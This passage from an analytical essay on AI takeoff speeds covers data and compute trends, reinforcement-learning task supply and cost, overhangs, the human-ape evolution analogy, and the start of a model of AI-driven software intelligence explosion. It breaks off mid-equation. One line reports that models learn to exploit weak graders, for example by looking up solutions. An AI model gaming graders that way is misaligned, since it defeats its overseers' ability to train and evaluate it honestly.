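accounted for 88 percent of the variation among the 49 models. The other 12 percent includes random noise, along with any cases where a recipe worked unusually well with particular data. The compute savings may overlap more than this suggests. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but when Patel and Han compared the oldest pair with the newest, they found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, which comes to about 15-fold over six years.

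The main weakness is scale, since Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as the largest of these models. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models. A small model has too little capacity to waste any on junk. A large one can absorb far more text, and strict filtering might leave it so little that it would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Some evidence for this comes from work with 10 to 1,000 times as much compute, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another.

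The result also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes patents, court opinions, scientific papers and computer code, did much worse than models trained on the older text from Reddit links. The benchmarks mostly consist of questions in ordinary English, so a large part of the Pile probably didn't help. The Pile models might well have done better than the Reddit-link models on a programming test.

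Most of the later collections are also different selections from the same web crawl. Developers can only select from a fixed stock so many times, and Patel and Han didn't test whether synthetic data can replace it. They also didn't study post-training, which they credit with many of the gains of the past two years.

### Training tasks

Developers place the tasks for reinforcement learning in environments. An environment, such as a working copy of a spreadsheet program, determines which actions the model can take and what each action does. A task adds a goal, such as making a table of revenue by region, and a grader that checks the result. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter and report that one environment of this kind might support hundreds of tasks.

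The first tasks were mostly mathematics and programming, because a computer can easily check the answers. Developers have since added office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. New companies have formed to supply these environments. One of them, Bespoke Labs, raised $40 million in July 2026 (Dina 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

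The public supply of training tasks has grown quickly too. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) brings together 23 open collections containing about 365,000 tasks. Some tasks come from records of programmers fixing real bugs and are graded with the original tests. The largest collection has more than 80,000 tasks, made by automatically inserting bugs into working software and keeping the tests that catch them.

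These counts overstate the useful supply. Prime Intellect checked the tasks in several collections by running the grader on the known solution, which should pass, and on the unchanged code, which should fail. In one collection, only 6,275 of 32,079 tasks passed this and other filters, although in another 17,202 of 20,181 did. Some rejected tasks had broken software or unreliable tests, and in others the grader accepted the unchanged code. The checks also miss tasks whose tests are too strict. If a test requires a certain error message, a model can fix the bug and still fail because it worded the message differently.

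Developers could afford many more tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, and the company Mechanize estimates that a developer spends around $2,400 on the compute to train on each one. At $1,000 each, a million tasks would cost $1 billion, plus $2.4 billion for the compute to train on them. For comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026 was about $19 billion.

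Quality is the harder problem. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A cheap, badly made task can waste more money in compute than a good one would have cost. Models also learn to exploit weak graders, for example by looking up the solution. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, the investor Zhan says he thinks every human-made environment has this weakness, and he prefers rewards from physical experiments.

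*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) argues that AI progress probably won't jump once developers have enough good tasks. Better environments probably drove much of the progress in late 2024 and the first part of 2025, so the trend already included their effect. A smooth trend is the sum of many advances, most of which feel enormous to the people who make them. The essay estimates that even a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress.

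This argument is a good reason to doubt that the next batch of training tasks will transform AI progress, but it is less convincing about the first batches. Before late 2024, developers trained language models on relatively few reinforcement learning tasks, and within about a year they were discussing billion-dollar budgets for them. An input that grows this fast from almost nothing can raise the overall rate of progress, even if further growth only sustains that rate. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute major gains in late 2025 to more compute for reinforcement learning. That compute would have achieved little without tasks to train on.

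How much the supply of training tasks limits progress depends on how well models apply what they learn to other kinds of work. If practice at expense reports also makes a model better at planning a budget, developers need only a modest range of tasks, but otherwise they need environments for every kind of work. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Millidge describes a future in which AI is extremely good at whatever people put into an environment but still falls short in the real world. He thinks this is unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some wider improvement. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees, however, said that mathematics doesn't transfer as well as other subjects, although it is cheap to turn into tasks.

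### Are algorithms a separate cause?

Estimates of software progress usually combine the effects of algorithms and data, and they vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply efficiency gains of roughly three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers newer models, includes post-training, and estimates 16- to 60-fold. Ho gives an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold.

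Even the progress that seems to come from algorithms may come from compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, measured at 2023 compute budgets. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this gain comes from two changes whose benefits grow with compute.

The larger of the two improvements was the move from LSTMs to Transformers. The other corrected a mistake in how developers were advised to use compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to train bigger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. The mistake made little difference in small training runs, but by 2023 correcting it improved compute efficiency about 3.7-fold. All the other improvements in Gundlach and colleagues' total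 together added only 2.6-fold.

A developer who never bought more chips would have missed most of the gains from better algorithms. At 10¹⁶ operations, those gains might total only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip performance, would give in ten years. Much of the progress that looks like a stream of inventions may therefore come from two inventions and growing compute budgets.

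The numbers are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate their LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude. Ho considers this extrapolation very bold, though he finds the general argument plausible. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than an earlier estimate for the same period, and better data might explain some of the difference.

Patel and Han also defend algorithms on more basic grounds, warning against concluding from their own experiment that model research hardly mattered. As networks and clusters of chips grow, the adjustments made during training can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, memory runs out, and training becomes impractically slow. Much of model research has gone into removing these obstacles. Small models rarely run into them, so an experiment with small models can't measure the benefit of that research.

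This seems right, and it means that progress can't be divided into a share from compute and a share from algorithms. The two do differ in timing, since the big design changes came in 2017 and 2022 while compute grew every year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a new design makes years of growth possible, and the budget then determines how fast that growth happens.

Small trials can miss such designs, as they could have missed the Transformer. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, might save 10 percent of compute at 10²⁰ operations but be four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues think some designs could do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. This dependence on scale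 also affects how far AI could improve its own software with a fixed number of chips.

### Overhangs

An overhang is a stock of unused compute, data or algorithms that developers can put to use quickly once an obstacle is gone. It can turn steady growth in inputs into a jump.

Suppose the compute available to a developer triples every year. In year 0 the developer uses all of it in one training run. After that, training fails on any larger cluster, and engineers don't find the cause until year 4. Ability rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in the compute the developer actually uses.

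| Year | Compute available | Compute used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 50 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 | 50 |
| 4 | 81 | 81 | 69 |
| 5 | 243 | 243 | 74 |

Normal progress would be 4.8 points a year, so the 19 points gained in year 4 equal about four years of progress, although nobody bought chips any faster that year. The jump came in year 4 because that was when the engineers repaired the problem, and it was so large because of the chips that had gone unused. If they had found the problem in year 1, there would have been no jump.

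By year 5 the score is also exactly what it would have been without the obstacle. A forecaster who extended the trend from before year 0 would be right about year 5, but one who looked only at the last three years would be surprised. With this kind of overhang, progress catches up to the earlier trend. A deliberate pause in training could create a similar overhang.

The effect is different if the stock builds up before AI developers have any use for it. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet beat all its rivals at recognizing images, after being trained on graphics chips developed for video games. AI had not fallen below its earlier trend while these chips improved, so starting to use them could take it well above that trend. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* counts the start of deep learning at scale, with AlexNet, as one of perhaps two massive breaks in the trend in about 20 years.

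There is currently a compute overhang. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories, so their compute can grow faster than the total supply for a while. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

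This compute overhang will more likely end in a slowdown than a jump. Suppose the leading laboratories had a fifth of all AI compute, and their compute grew fivefold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold. Their share would double each year, and they would have all of it in a little over two years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the total.

The records of bug fixes that now serve as training tasks were a data overhang. Programmers had been publishing them for years before any model could learn much from attempting the fixes. Data that nobody has collected or made suitable for training doesn't count as an overhang, because developers can't use it quickly.

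An algorithmic overhang consists of methods that people already know but can't yet use well, such as a design that only works well with more compute than anyone has. Mistakes can also create a small overhang. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* suggests that developers usually get something wrong in their largest training runs, because they are always moving to new clusters and trying new methods. If compute stopped growing, they could still make some easy gains by doing these runs properly. The essay describes a gain of more than fourfold as hard to imagine, so this would add about half a year of progress rather than a dramatic jump.

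### The learner still matters

More compute, data and training tasks help only if the learner can use them. LSTMs, for example, learned much less than Transformers from the same text, even with equal compute. Researchers in human evolution have a similar dispute over why other apes didn't benefit from culture as people did.

Patel and Han's experiment doesn't answer this objection, because it only compared Transformers, which were already good at using text. Among these models, the effects of data and model recipes were mostly additive, so better data helped each model about equally. The newer data might have helped an LSTM much less.

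The objection is even stronger for training tasks. The usual algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at the same task, so if every attempt fails, there is nothing to learn from. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average has less than a 1 percent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. For a model that succeeds once in 100 tries, the chance is 47 percent. A task that is useless for training one model can therefore be valuable for training its successor, even though the task hasn't changed.

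Barber and Denain's interviewees want tasks that the current model solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time. As the model improves, some tasks that were too hard become useful for training, while others become too easy. If many existing tasks were only slightly too hard, the supply of useful tasks can grow quickly without anyone making more.

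Someone who favors the environmental explanation can reply that a driver is whatever changed, and that the learner has stayed much the same since 2017. A talk by Dwarkesh Patel, transcribed in Web Directions' *The data black hole at the center of AI*, gives this some support. He says it isn't clear that models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data over the last few years. If they haven't, they know and do more mainly because developers have given them more to learn from. The reply works for that period, but it doesn't explain why this environment suits Transformers so well, and it wouldn't cover a new kind of learner that needed much less data.

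Researchers could test the reply by extending Patel and Han's grid to include an LSTM and other older learners, collections of reinforcement learning tasks, and larger models. If new data and tasks improved every learner by a similar amount, most of the improvement would be due to the environment. If the older learners hardly improved, the environment would matter only in combination with the right design.

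Separating a model's own improvement from changes in its environment will become harder as models produce more of that environment. Language models have already produced some of the tasks in Prime Intellect's collection by rewriting questions from a programming forum and keeping only the tasks that ran correctly. When a better model writes better tasks for the next model, the environment improves because the earlier model improved.

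## Why humans pulled ahead of other apes

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about six or seven million years ago. Today there are more than eight billion people and probably fewer than 300,000 wild chimpanzees, and only people build cities or do science. Writers on takeoff cite this case more than any other because seven million years is short by evolutionary standards and the two species' brains look fairly similar. If a modest change made apes so much more capable, one might do the same for AI.

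How sudden the change looks depends on the scale, as it does for AI benchmarks. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander (2022) compares animal evolution, starting 500 million years ago, with AI research, starting in the mid-1950s. On that scale, seven million years of evolution correspond to about one year of AI research. Alexander admits that the comparison is forced. If evolution is counted from the earliest primates, perhaps 65 million years ago, seven million years correspond to nearly eight years of research.

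### A larger brain

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* treats the gap between humans and other apes as a threshold effect. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra engineering module to explain the Moon landings. The main anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times larger, a size our ancestors' brains reached in small steps.

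Neuron counts support the claim that human brains are similar to those of other apes. In 2009, Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved the brains of four men, counted the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid, and estimated that each brain had about 86 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel estimates that chimpanzees have about 28 billion. Humans have roughly as many neurons as you would expect in a primate with a brain that size, so ours looks like an enlarged primate brain.

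Rhesus monkeys have about 6.4 billion neurons. Chimpanzees have 4.4 times as many, and humans have 3.1 times as many as chimpanzees. The step from monkey to chimpanzee was therefore proportionally larger, but it had far smaller consequences. If there was a threshold in size, it lay between chimpanzees and humans. Size also can't be enough by itself. Elephants have three times as many neurons as people, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. By one 2014 count, long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many neurons as people in the neocortex, the outer layer that people rely on for language and reasoning.

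Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that brain size explains very little of why humans pulled ahead of other apes. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an early ancestor's brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, humans would probably have evolved much faster. He infers that most of the difference comes from better algorithms.

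He does conclude from brain size that extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used. The brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, so if better algorithms had merely allowed the same thinking with fewer neurons, brains should have shrunk to save food. Instead, they grew. This is decent evidence that returns to intelligence didn't fall sharply on the way to humans, but it doesn't show whether there was a threshold.

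The timing is a bigger problem for the brain-size explanation. According to Edge's *Mirror Neurons and Imitation Learning as the Driving Force* (2000), the human brain had almost reached its present size about 250,000 years ago. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours but never built a city. A large brain may have been necessary for everything that followed, but most of what now separates us from chimpanzees appeared long after the brain had nearly reached its present size.

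### Language as a single mutation

In *Why Only Us* (2016), Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky propose a single enabling ability. They argue that human language depends on one mental operation, called Merge, which joins two items into a new unit. Merge joins "old" and "bridge" into "old bridge", then joins that to "the". Because Merge can work on its own results, a limited vocabulary is enough for an unlimited number of thoughts.

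Berwick and Chomsky say that an animal either has Merge in full or lacks it entirely. They suggest that a small genetic change produced it in one individual between about 200,000 and 60,000 years ago. Merge would have first helped its carriers think and plan, and only later helped them communicate.

In 2019, Martins and Boeckx replied that a simple operation needn't have a simple biological basis. Merge may be indivisible as a formal operation and still require several changes in the brain, which could have come at different times and for different reasons.

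De Boer and colleagues (2020) compared the odds of a single mutation with a huge effect against those of several mutations with smaller effects. Most new mutations disappear by chance, even useful ones. If a mutation gives its carriers a fraction *s* more offspring, its chance of spreading through a large population is roughly 2*s*, so one with a 1 percent advantage disappears about 98 percent of the time. A mutation with a huge advantage is much more likely to spread once it exists, but such mutations are much rarer, and De Boer and colleagues found that the rarity matters more. The most likely history is a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects. This doesn't rule out a single mutation, but evolutionary theory gives no special reason to believe in one.

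A late date for language is also hard to reconcile with human genetics. Any healthy child can learn any language, yet the ancestors of some southern African peoples seem to have begun separating from everyone else's more than 200,000 years ago. The capacity for language was therefore probably in place by then, unless later contact between the groups spread it. If the capacity is that old, its arrival can't explain why technology sped up during the last 100,000 years.

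### Learning from other people

Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 nonverbal tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks, such as finding a hidden reward, judging quantities or choosing a tool, tested understanding of the physical world. Others tested social skills, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze.

| Group | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
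|---|---|---|
| Children | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees | about 68% | about 33 to 36% |
| Orangutans | about 59% | about 33 to 36% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills let them acquire their other skills. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis. If people were simply more intelligent in general, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task, but they were not.

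Leavens and colleagues later objected that the comparison was unfair to the apes. The experimenters were human, and the children had lived with humans all their lives, while many of the apes had lost their mothers and grown up in sanctuaries. These differences probably exaggerate the social gap. They don't explain why chimpanzees did about as well as the children on the physical tasks, although we can't assume chimpanzees would do as well as six-year-olds.

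Dean and colleagues (2012) tested whether animals build on what others have learned. They gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a three-stage puzzle box in which each stage required the previous solution and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children often taught, copied and shared with one another, which the chimpanzees and monkeys hardly did.

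The anthropologist Joseph Henrich emphasizes in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) how little people can do without inherited knowledge. In 1861, three members of the Burke and Wills expedition were stranded in the Australian interior. They ate nardoo, a local fern, but didn't prepare it as the Yandruwandha people did, and it probably destroyed the vitamin B1 in their bodies. Two died, and the third survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. All three had modern human brains, and other people were living well in the same place.

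Kanzi, a bonobo, had access to human culture because he grew up among researchers who spoke to him and used a keyboard of symbols. In a test of 660 spoken requests, many of them new to him, he responded correctly to 72 percent, compared with 66 percent for a two-year-old girl. Unlike Kanzi, the girl went on to speak fluently.

People without culture can't do much, and apes with culture get further than other apes but soon stop progressing. Here too, the brain and culture work together, so it makes little sense to ask what share of human success comes from each.

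### How many people it takes to keep a skill

A model that Henrich published in 2004 shows how the learner and its surroundings interact. In a group of *N* people, everyone tries to copy the most skilled. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or talent. The average skill then changes in each generation by

β · (0.577 + ln *N*) − α

where α is how much skill learners typically lose in copying, and β is how much the results vary. Larger groups have an advantage because they are more likely to include someone who improves on the original.

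Suppose β is 1. If α is 7, a skill declines in groups of fewer than about 620 people and improves in larger ones. If better teaching reduces α to 6, the threshold falls to about 230 people. Poor imitators with an α of 12 would need a group of about 91,000, far more than any ape could watch.

All three explanations appear in this equation. The critical group size is a threshold, a better ability to imitate lowers it, and a growing population can cross it without any change in the learners. Someone who saw only the resulting burst of technology couldn't tell whether imitation had improved or the group had grown.

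Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia roughly 12,000 years ago. Its few thousand inhabitants seem to have stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Other researchers dispute this, partly because the Tasmanians may have found easier ways to get food.

The model assumes that a group already has some culture. Henrich thinks most species never reach that point, because the drawbacks of a large brain outweigh its benefits unless there is plenty to learn from others, and there is little to learn until animals have brains that can preserve knowledge. Once our ancestors got past this obstacle, natural selection favored those who were better at learning useful knowledge, and these better learners accumulated more of it. Social learning may therefore have been both a cause and a result of larger brains.

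### Which explanation fits which step

The dates help to separate the explanations, because the main steps were far apart.

| Step | Approximate date | Most likely driver |
|---|---|---|
| Brains roughly triple in size | 2.5 million to 300,000 years ago | Gradual change in the learner, perhaps in a loop with culture |
| Ornaments, art and long-distance trade | 150,000 to 50,000 years ago | Larger, better-connected groups passing a threshold |
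| Farming | From about 11,500 years ago | A stable climate (environmental change) |
| Industry | From about 250 years ago | Accumulated knowledge (environmental change) |

Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* notes that brain size changed little between six and four million years ago, while our ancestors were starting to walk upright. The great expansion came later, but technology didn't advance faster as brains grew. People made broadly similar stone handaxes for more than a million years during this growth.

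Archaeologists used to see the next step as a sudden revolution in Europe about 45,000 years ago. In 2000, McBrearty and Brooks argued that many of its elements had appeared much earlier in Africa, at different times and places. People in Morocco, for example, were making shell beads about 140,000 years ago. Some of these practices disappeared and came back, which is hard to explain by a mutation, since people don't lose a useful gene and then regain it.

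Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) attribute this pattern to population density. They extended Henrich's model to many groups that exchange members and found that dense or well-connected populations can keep more complex skills. Using genetic data, they estimated that Europe about 45,000 years ago was as densely populated as sub-Saharan Africa had been about 100,000 years ago. A single density threshold could therefore explain why similar behavior appeared in the two regions at such different dates.

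But population estimates for that period are rough. Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that the models assume people can identify and copy the best performer, and that recent hunter-gatherers with larger populations don't consistently have more complex tools. Population density still explains skills that come and go better than a change in the brain does.

The case for an environmental driver is strongest for farming. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argue that farming was impossible during the last ice age. The climate was dry and could change drastically within decades, so a crop that did well for one generation might fail for the next. The air also held about a third less carbon dioxide than it did in later preindustrial times, which slowed plant growth. The climate became warmer, wetter and much steadier about 11,600 years ago. Over the next several thousand years, people began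 farming independently in perhaps ten parts of the world, including the Americas, which had little or no contact with the rest. These populations are very unlikely to have all evolved the same new mental ability at about the same time.

Climate can't fully explain why farming began, because there was also a warm period from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, and nobody is known to have farmed then. People at that time may have been too few, known too little about plants, or still lacked some ability. Chimpanzees have lived through both warm periods without farming. The climate explains when farming started, but only among people who were already able to farm.

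Industrialization happened too quickly for genetic change to matter much, because only about ten generations have passed since the first factories. Historians disagree about why it began in Britain, and their explanations include coal, high wages, political institutions and science. These are all features of people's surroundings, including the knowledge passed down to them.

By these dates, the most dramatic gains came after the brain had stopped growing. A visitor 200,000 years ago would have seen people with fire and spears, but probably wouldn't have guessed that one species of ape would soon dominate the planet. Changes in people's ability to learn were necessary and mostly came first, but the later accelerations came mainly from changes in what there was to learn and how many people were learning it.

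### The argument from a small final change

Yudkowsky thinks the human case shows that a small change can have a very broad effect. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), he lists faculties chimpanzees already have, including imagination, a store of concepts, and memory for events and skills. He suggests that adding "some reflection" to these gives a human. By reflection he means roughly a brain's ability to model and control itself.

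His main evidence is how many things people can do. Natural selection never favored anyone for skill in metallurgy or nuclear physics, and it had time to add only a limited number of genes. Yet brains that evolved for making handaxes and outwitting other people can also build a nuclear plant. So for at least some mind designs, a small addition gives a great deal of general ability, and AI developers could come across such an addition too.

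The comparison with a missing machine part isn't exact, as Yudkowsky himself says in a passage on Issa Rice's wiki. Every one of our ancestors had to survive and reproduce, so none could have had a nearly finished human mind that didn't work. Engineers can leave a machine broken for years until they find the last part. In this respect, a jump from adding one missing piece is more plausible in AI than in evolution, which also means that human evolution isn't an example of such a jump.

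Culture weakens the argument from breadth, because nobody has ever built a nuclear plant alone or worked out the necessary physics from nothing. In 2013, Yudkowsky acknowledged that the more of our success we credit to large populations and writing, the less we can credit to better brains. He also replied that chimpanzees who could share all their knowledge would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. This seems right, so at least some of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in the individual brain.

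If humans pulled ahead because their brains grew larger, language models should already have provided some evidence. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* cites an unofficial estimate that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, about 1,200 times as many as GPT-2 had four years earlier. That is more than six triplings, each comparable to the difference in size between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's. Several of these triplings brought useful new abilities, but none had an effect like the rise of humans. The next one still could, but tripling the size is clearly not enough in general.

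### Evolution was not selecting for technology

Christiano (2018) gives the best-known reply in *Takeoff speeds*. Natural selection favored chimpanzees that were good at living as chimpanzees, which has little to do with designing tools or accumulating knowledge. Simple changes could therefore plausibly make chimpanzees much better at those things. Once circumstances changed so that such skills helped our ancestors reproduce, the skills improved quickly.

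AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful. If a simple change would make a product far more useful, they will probably find it while the product is still weak in other ways. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years but has no sales department. When it starts one, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions. Such a jump can happen only at a company that had been unusually uninterested in selling.

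Christiano's reply explains how the usefulness of brains could have jumped while brains themselves changed gradually. It also predicts that AI will become general at an earlier and weaker stage than apes did. Language models seem to fit this prediction. They could discuss almost any subject well before they could do most jobs, and companies were selling them long before they approached human ability.

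Yudkowsky objects that this is mostly an argument from ignorance. It rests on the claim that evolution worked differently and a default assumption that progress will be smooth, without showing what the curve for AI should look like. He accepts that the first general AI might well have a simpler design than a chimpanzee's brain. But he argues that its developers could then give it a hundred times as much computing power, which no ape could get.

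Both are partly right. Christiano gives a good reason not to infer a jump in AI from the jump in human power, but his argument is not evidence that AI will progress smoothly. That evidence has to come from AI and other technologies.

### How easily could animals have evolved culture?

Christiano's argument also depends on why other animals have so little culture. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo gives three possible reasons and estimates how likely each is to be the most important. Culture may not be very useful to animals that lack human-level abilities in other areas (40 percent), natural selection may not have favored culture directely even though it would have been useful (45 percent), or culture may be too complex for such animals to evolve (15 percent).

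Only the second reason clearly supports Christiano. Language needs a speaker and a listener, and listeners have to worry about lies, so a mutation that would help the whole group may do little for the first animal that has it. But chimpanzees and other animals have evolved ways of helping one another despite similar problems. If early forms of culture were even more useful than this kind of help, it is strange that they are so rare.

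The first reason suggests a threshold. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the skill dies out the first time someone fails. The chain-reaction formula, 1 / (1 − *p*), then gives the average number of people who ever have the skill, counting the first. This is 10 when *p* is 90 percent and 20 when it is 95 percent. A small improvement in copying can therefore make culture much more valuable, regardless of what natural selection favors. The effect would be less abrupt in a real population, because some skills are much easier to copy than others. A slightly better imitator might preserve a few more techniques, starting with the easiest, long before it could preserve boatbuilding.

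Ngo also doubts that AI researchers are as alert as Christiano assumes. Someone who had studied chimpanzees but never seen culture would probably not have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. AI researchers have overlooked important ideas before, including neural networks, which many of them dismissed for years. They also leave most of the detailed design to training, which rewards whatever they can measure. So they might aim for useful AI in general and still fail to train for the ability that matters most.

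Ngo gives a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that people will continually pursue all simple and powerful changes to AI. If Christiano's argument needed both, and they were independent, it would have a 15 percent chance of being sound. But requiring people to pursue every such change seems too strict. Developers can miss a good idea for several years and still find it sooner, and at a lower level of ability, than a process that wasn't selecting for usefulness would. Ngo moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff, which seems reasonable given how uncertain these estimates are.

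### The bottleneck between generations

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (Pope, 2023) argues that we should stop using human evolution to forecast AI at all. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but without culture nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only a small genetic change passes to the next generation. Human culture changed this by letting children start with some of what their parents had learned.

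Pope estimates that culture could advance about 100,000 times as fast as evolution, even if it preserved only one ten-thousandth of what people learn. The estimate assumes that a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution makes one.

On this account, brains improved smoothly, but human progress sped up greatly once people could pass on the enormous amount of learning that had been going to waste. AI developers put most of their training compute into one large model, rather than running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and slightly adjusting the design. Pope therefore sees no similar pool of wasted learning that could suddenly speed up AI progress by as large a factor.

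The estimate of 100,000 is very sensitive to how much culture preserves. If people kept only one billionth of what they learned, culture would be about as fast as evolution. The estimate also treats an update to one brain as equal to an update to a whole species' genes, which is hard to justify. People who made handaxes must have learned from one another, yet their technology barely changed for hundreds of thousands of years, so they were probably preserving very little new knowledge. Pope's bottleneck explains how progress could become so fast, but explaining when it did still requires something like Henrich's critical group size.

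AI has a similar bottleneck, since models without continual learning lose most of what they work out in use. However, the waste is much smaller than in animals. The amounts of compute that developers use to train models and to run them are probably within a factor of ten or so of each other, not a factor of a billion. Retaining everything that models learn in use could bring large gains, but probably not as large as those culture brought humans.

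Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out new data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than people do. But Pope thinks we should judge these possibilities from evidence about AI, and expects the resulting changes to be less abrupt than the human one.

### A model that starts with human culture

Language models also differ from early humans in that their training data already contains much of what people have learned over thousands of years. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the beginning. Improving a model lets it make better use of this accumulated knowledge, almost none of which was available to an early human with a better brain.

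Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the most important human gains can happen only once. People went from having no symbolic language to having one, and from no accumulating technology to a great deal of it. Later improvements can extend these gains but can't repeat the first step. Vinding adds that these gains came through culture, between early and modern humans, so comparing individual human and chimpanzee brains is misleading.

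The first step wasn't quite from zero, because chimpanzees can also pass on skills that they wouldn't have discovered alone, though they don't seem to build much on them. In 2024, van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that 66 chimpanzees had failed for three months to work out how to get food from a machine, but 14 of them learned the method after the researchers trained a few chimpanzees to demonstrate it.

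We also may not be close to the limit of what sharing knowledge can achieve. Yudkowsky suggested in 2013 that humans could be 1 percent of the way past the communication threshold rather than 99 percent. People take years to pass on a skill, while an AI system can copy all its knowledge exactly. He also considered that going from no sharing to a little sharing might matter far more than any later improvement, but asked why, if so, the printing press had such a large effect.

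The copying formula supports Yudkowsky's view. Raising copying accuracy from 0 to 1 percent hardly lengthens the chain, but raising it from 98 to 99 percent doubles the length from 50 to 100. But the formula covers only how long skills survive, and books already preserve a lot of knowledge almost perfectly. AI would gain more from sharing practical skills that people find hard to write down, such as knowing which experiments are worth trying.

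The human case shows that general intelligence is possible and that a brain can reach it with about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. As Yudkowsky points out, this counts against claims that each gain in intelligence must require vastly more hardware. The human case also shows that abilities can have huge consequences long after they first appear, once the population, the climate or the stock of knowledge changes, so anyone who judged early humans by their achievements 100,000 years ago would have badly underestimated them.

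We can't infer from human evolution how fast AI will take off. It is only one case, several things changed together, and we could only have observed a case in which intelligence evolved. The explanations that most resemble a sudden jump in AI, a brain-size threshold and a single mutation, are also the least well supported. The better-supported ones, social learning and accumulated culture, involve a bottleneck that AI training has largely avoided. I think anyone who expected a jump mainly because humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees should therefore be less confident, but someone who expected one because AI might improve itself has little reason to change their mind.

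## When AI does AI research

An AI system that can do AI research involves all three drivers. Research skill is an ability, which AI systems may gain gradually or suddenly. Once they have it, their work adds to the inputs for further progress, such as research effort, training tasks and data, so the next model develops in a richer environment. This is Good's feedback loop. Whether each round of progress comes faster than the last depends on a threshold. If progress accelerates while the stock of chips stays fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

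### The growth equation

Most attempts to model this loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software in the form

growth rate of *A* = θ · *I*^λ · *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is software efficiency, *I* is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well research divides among more people. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. For example, developers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and then they have to find a less obvious improvement.

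Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *I* grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *I* with *A* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^*g*, with *g* = 1 + λ − β

where *k* is a constant. The growth rate is then *k* · *A*^(λ − β), which rises as software improves if λ is larger than β. In other words, the loop accelerates if

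*r* = λ/β

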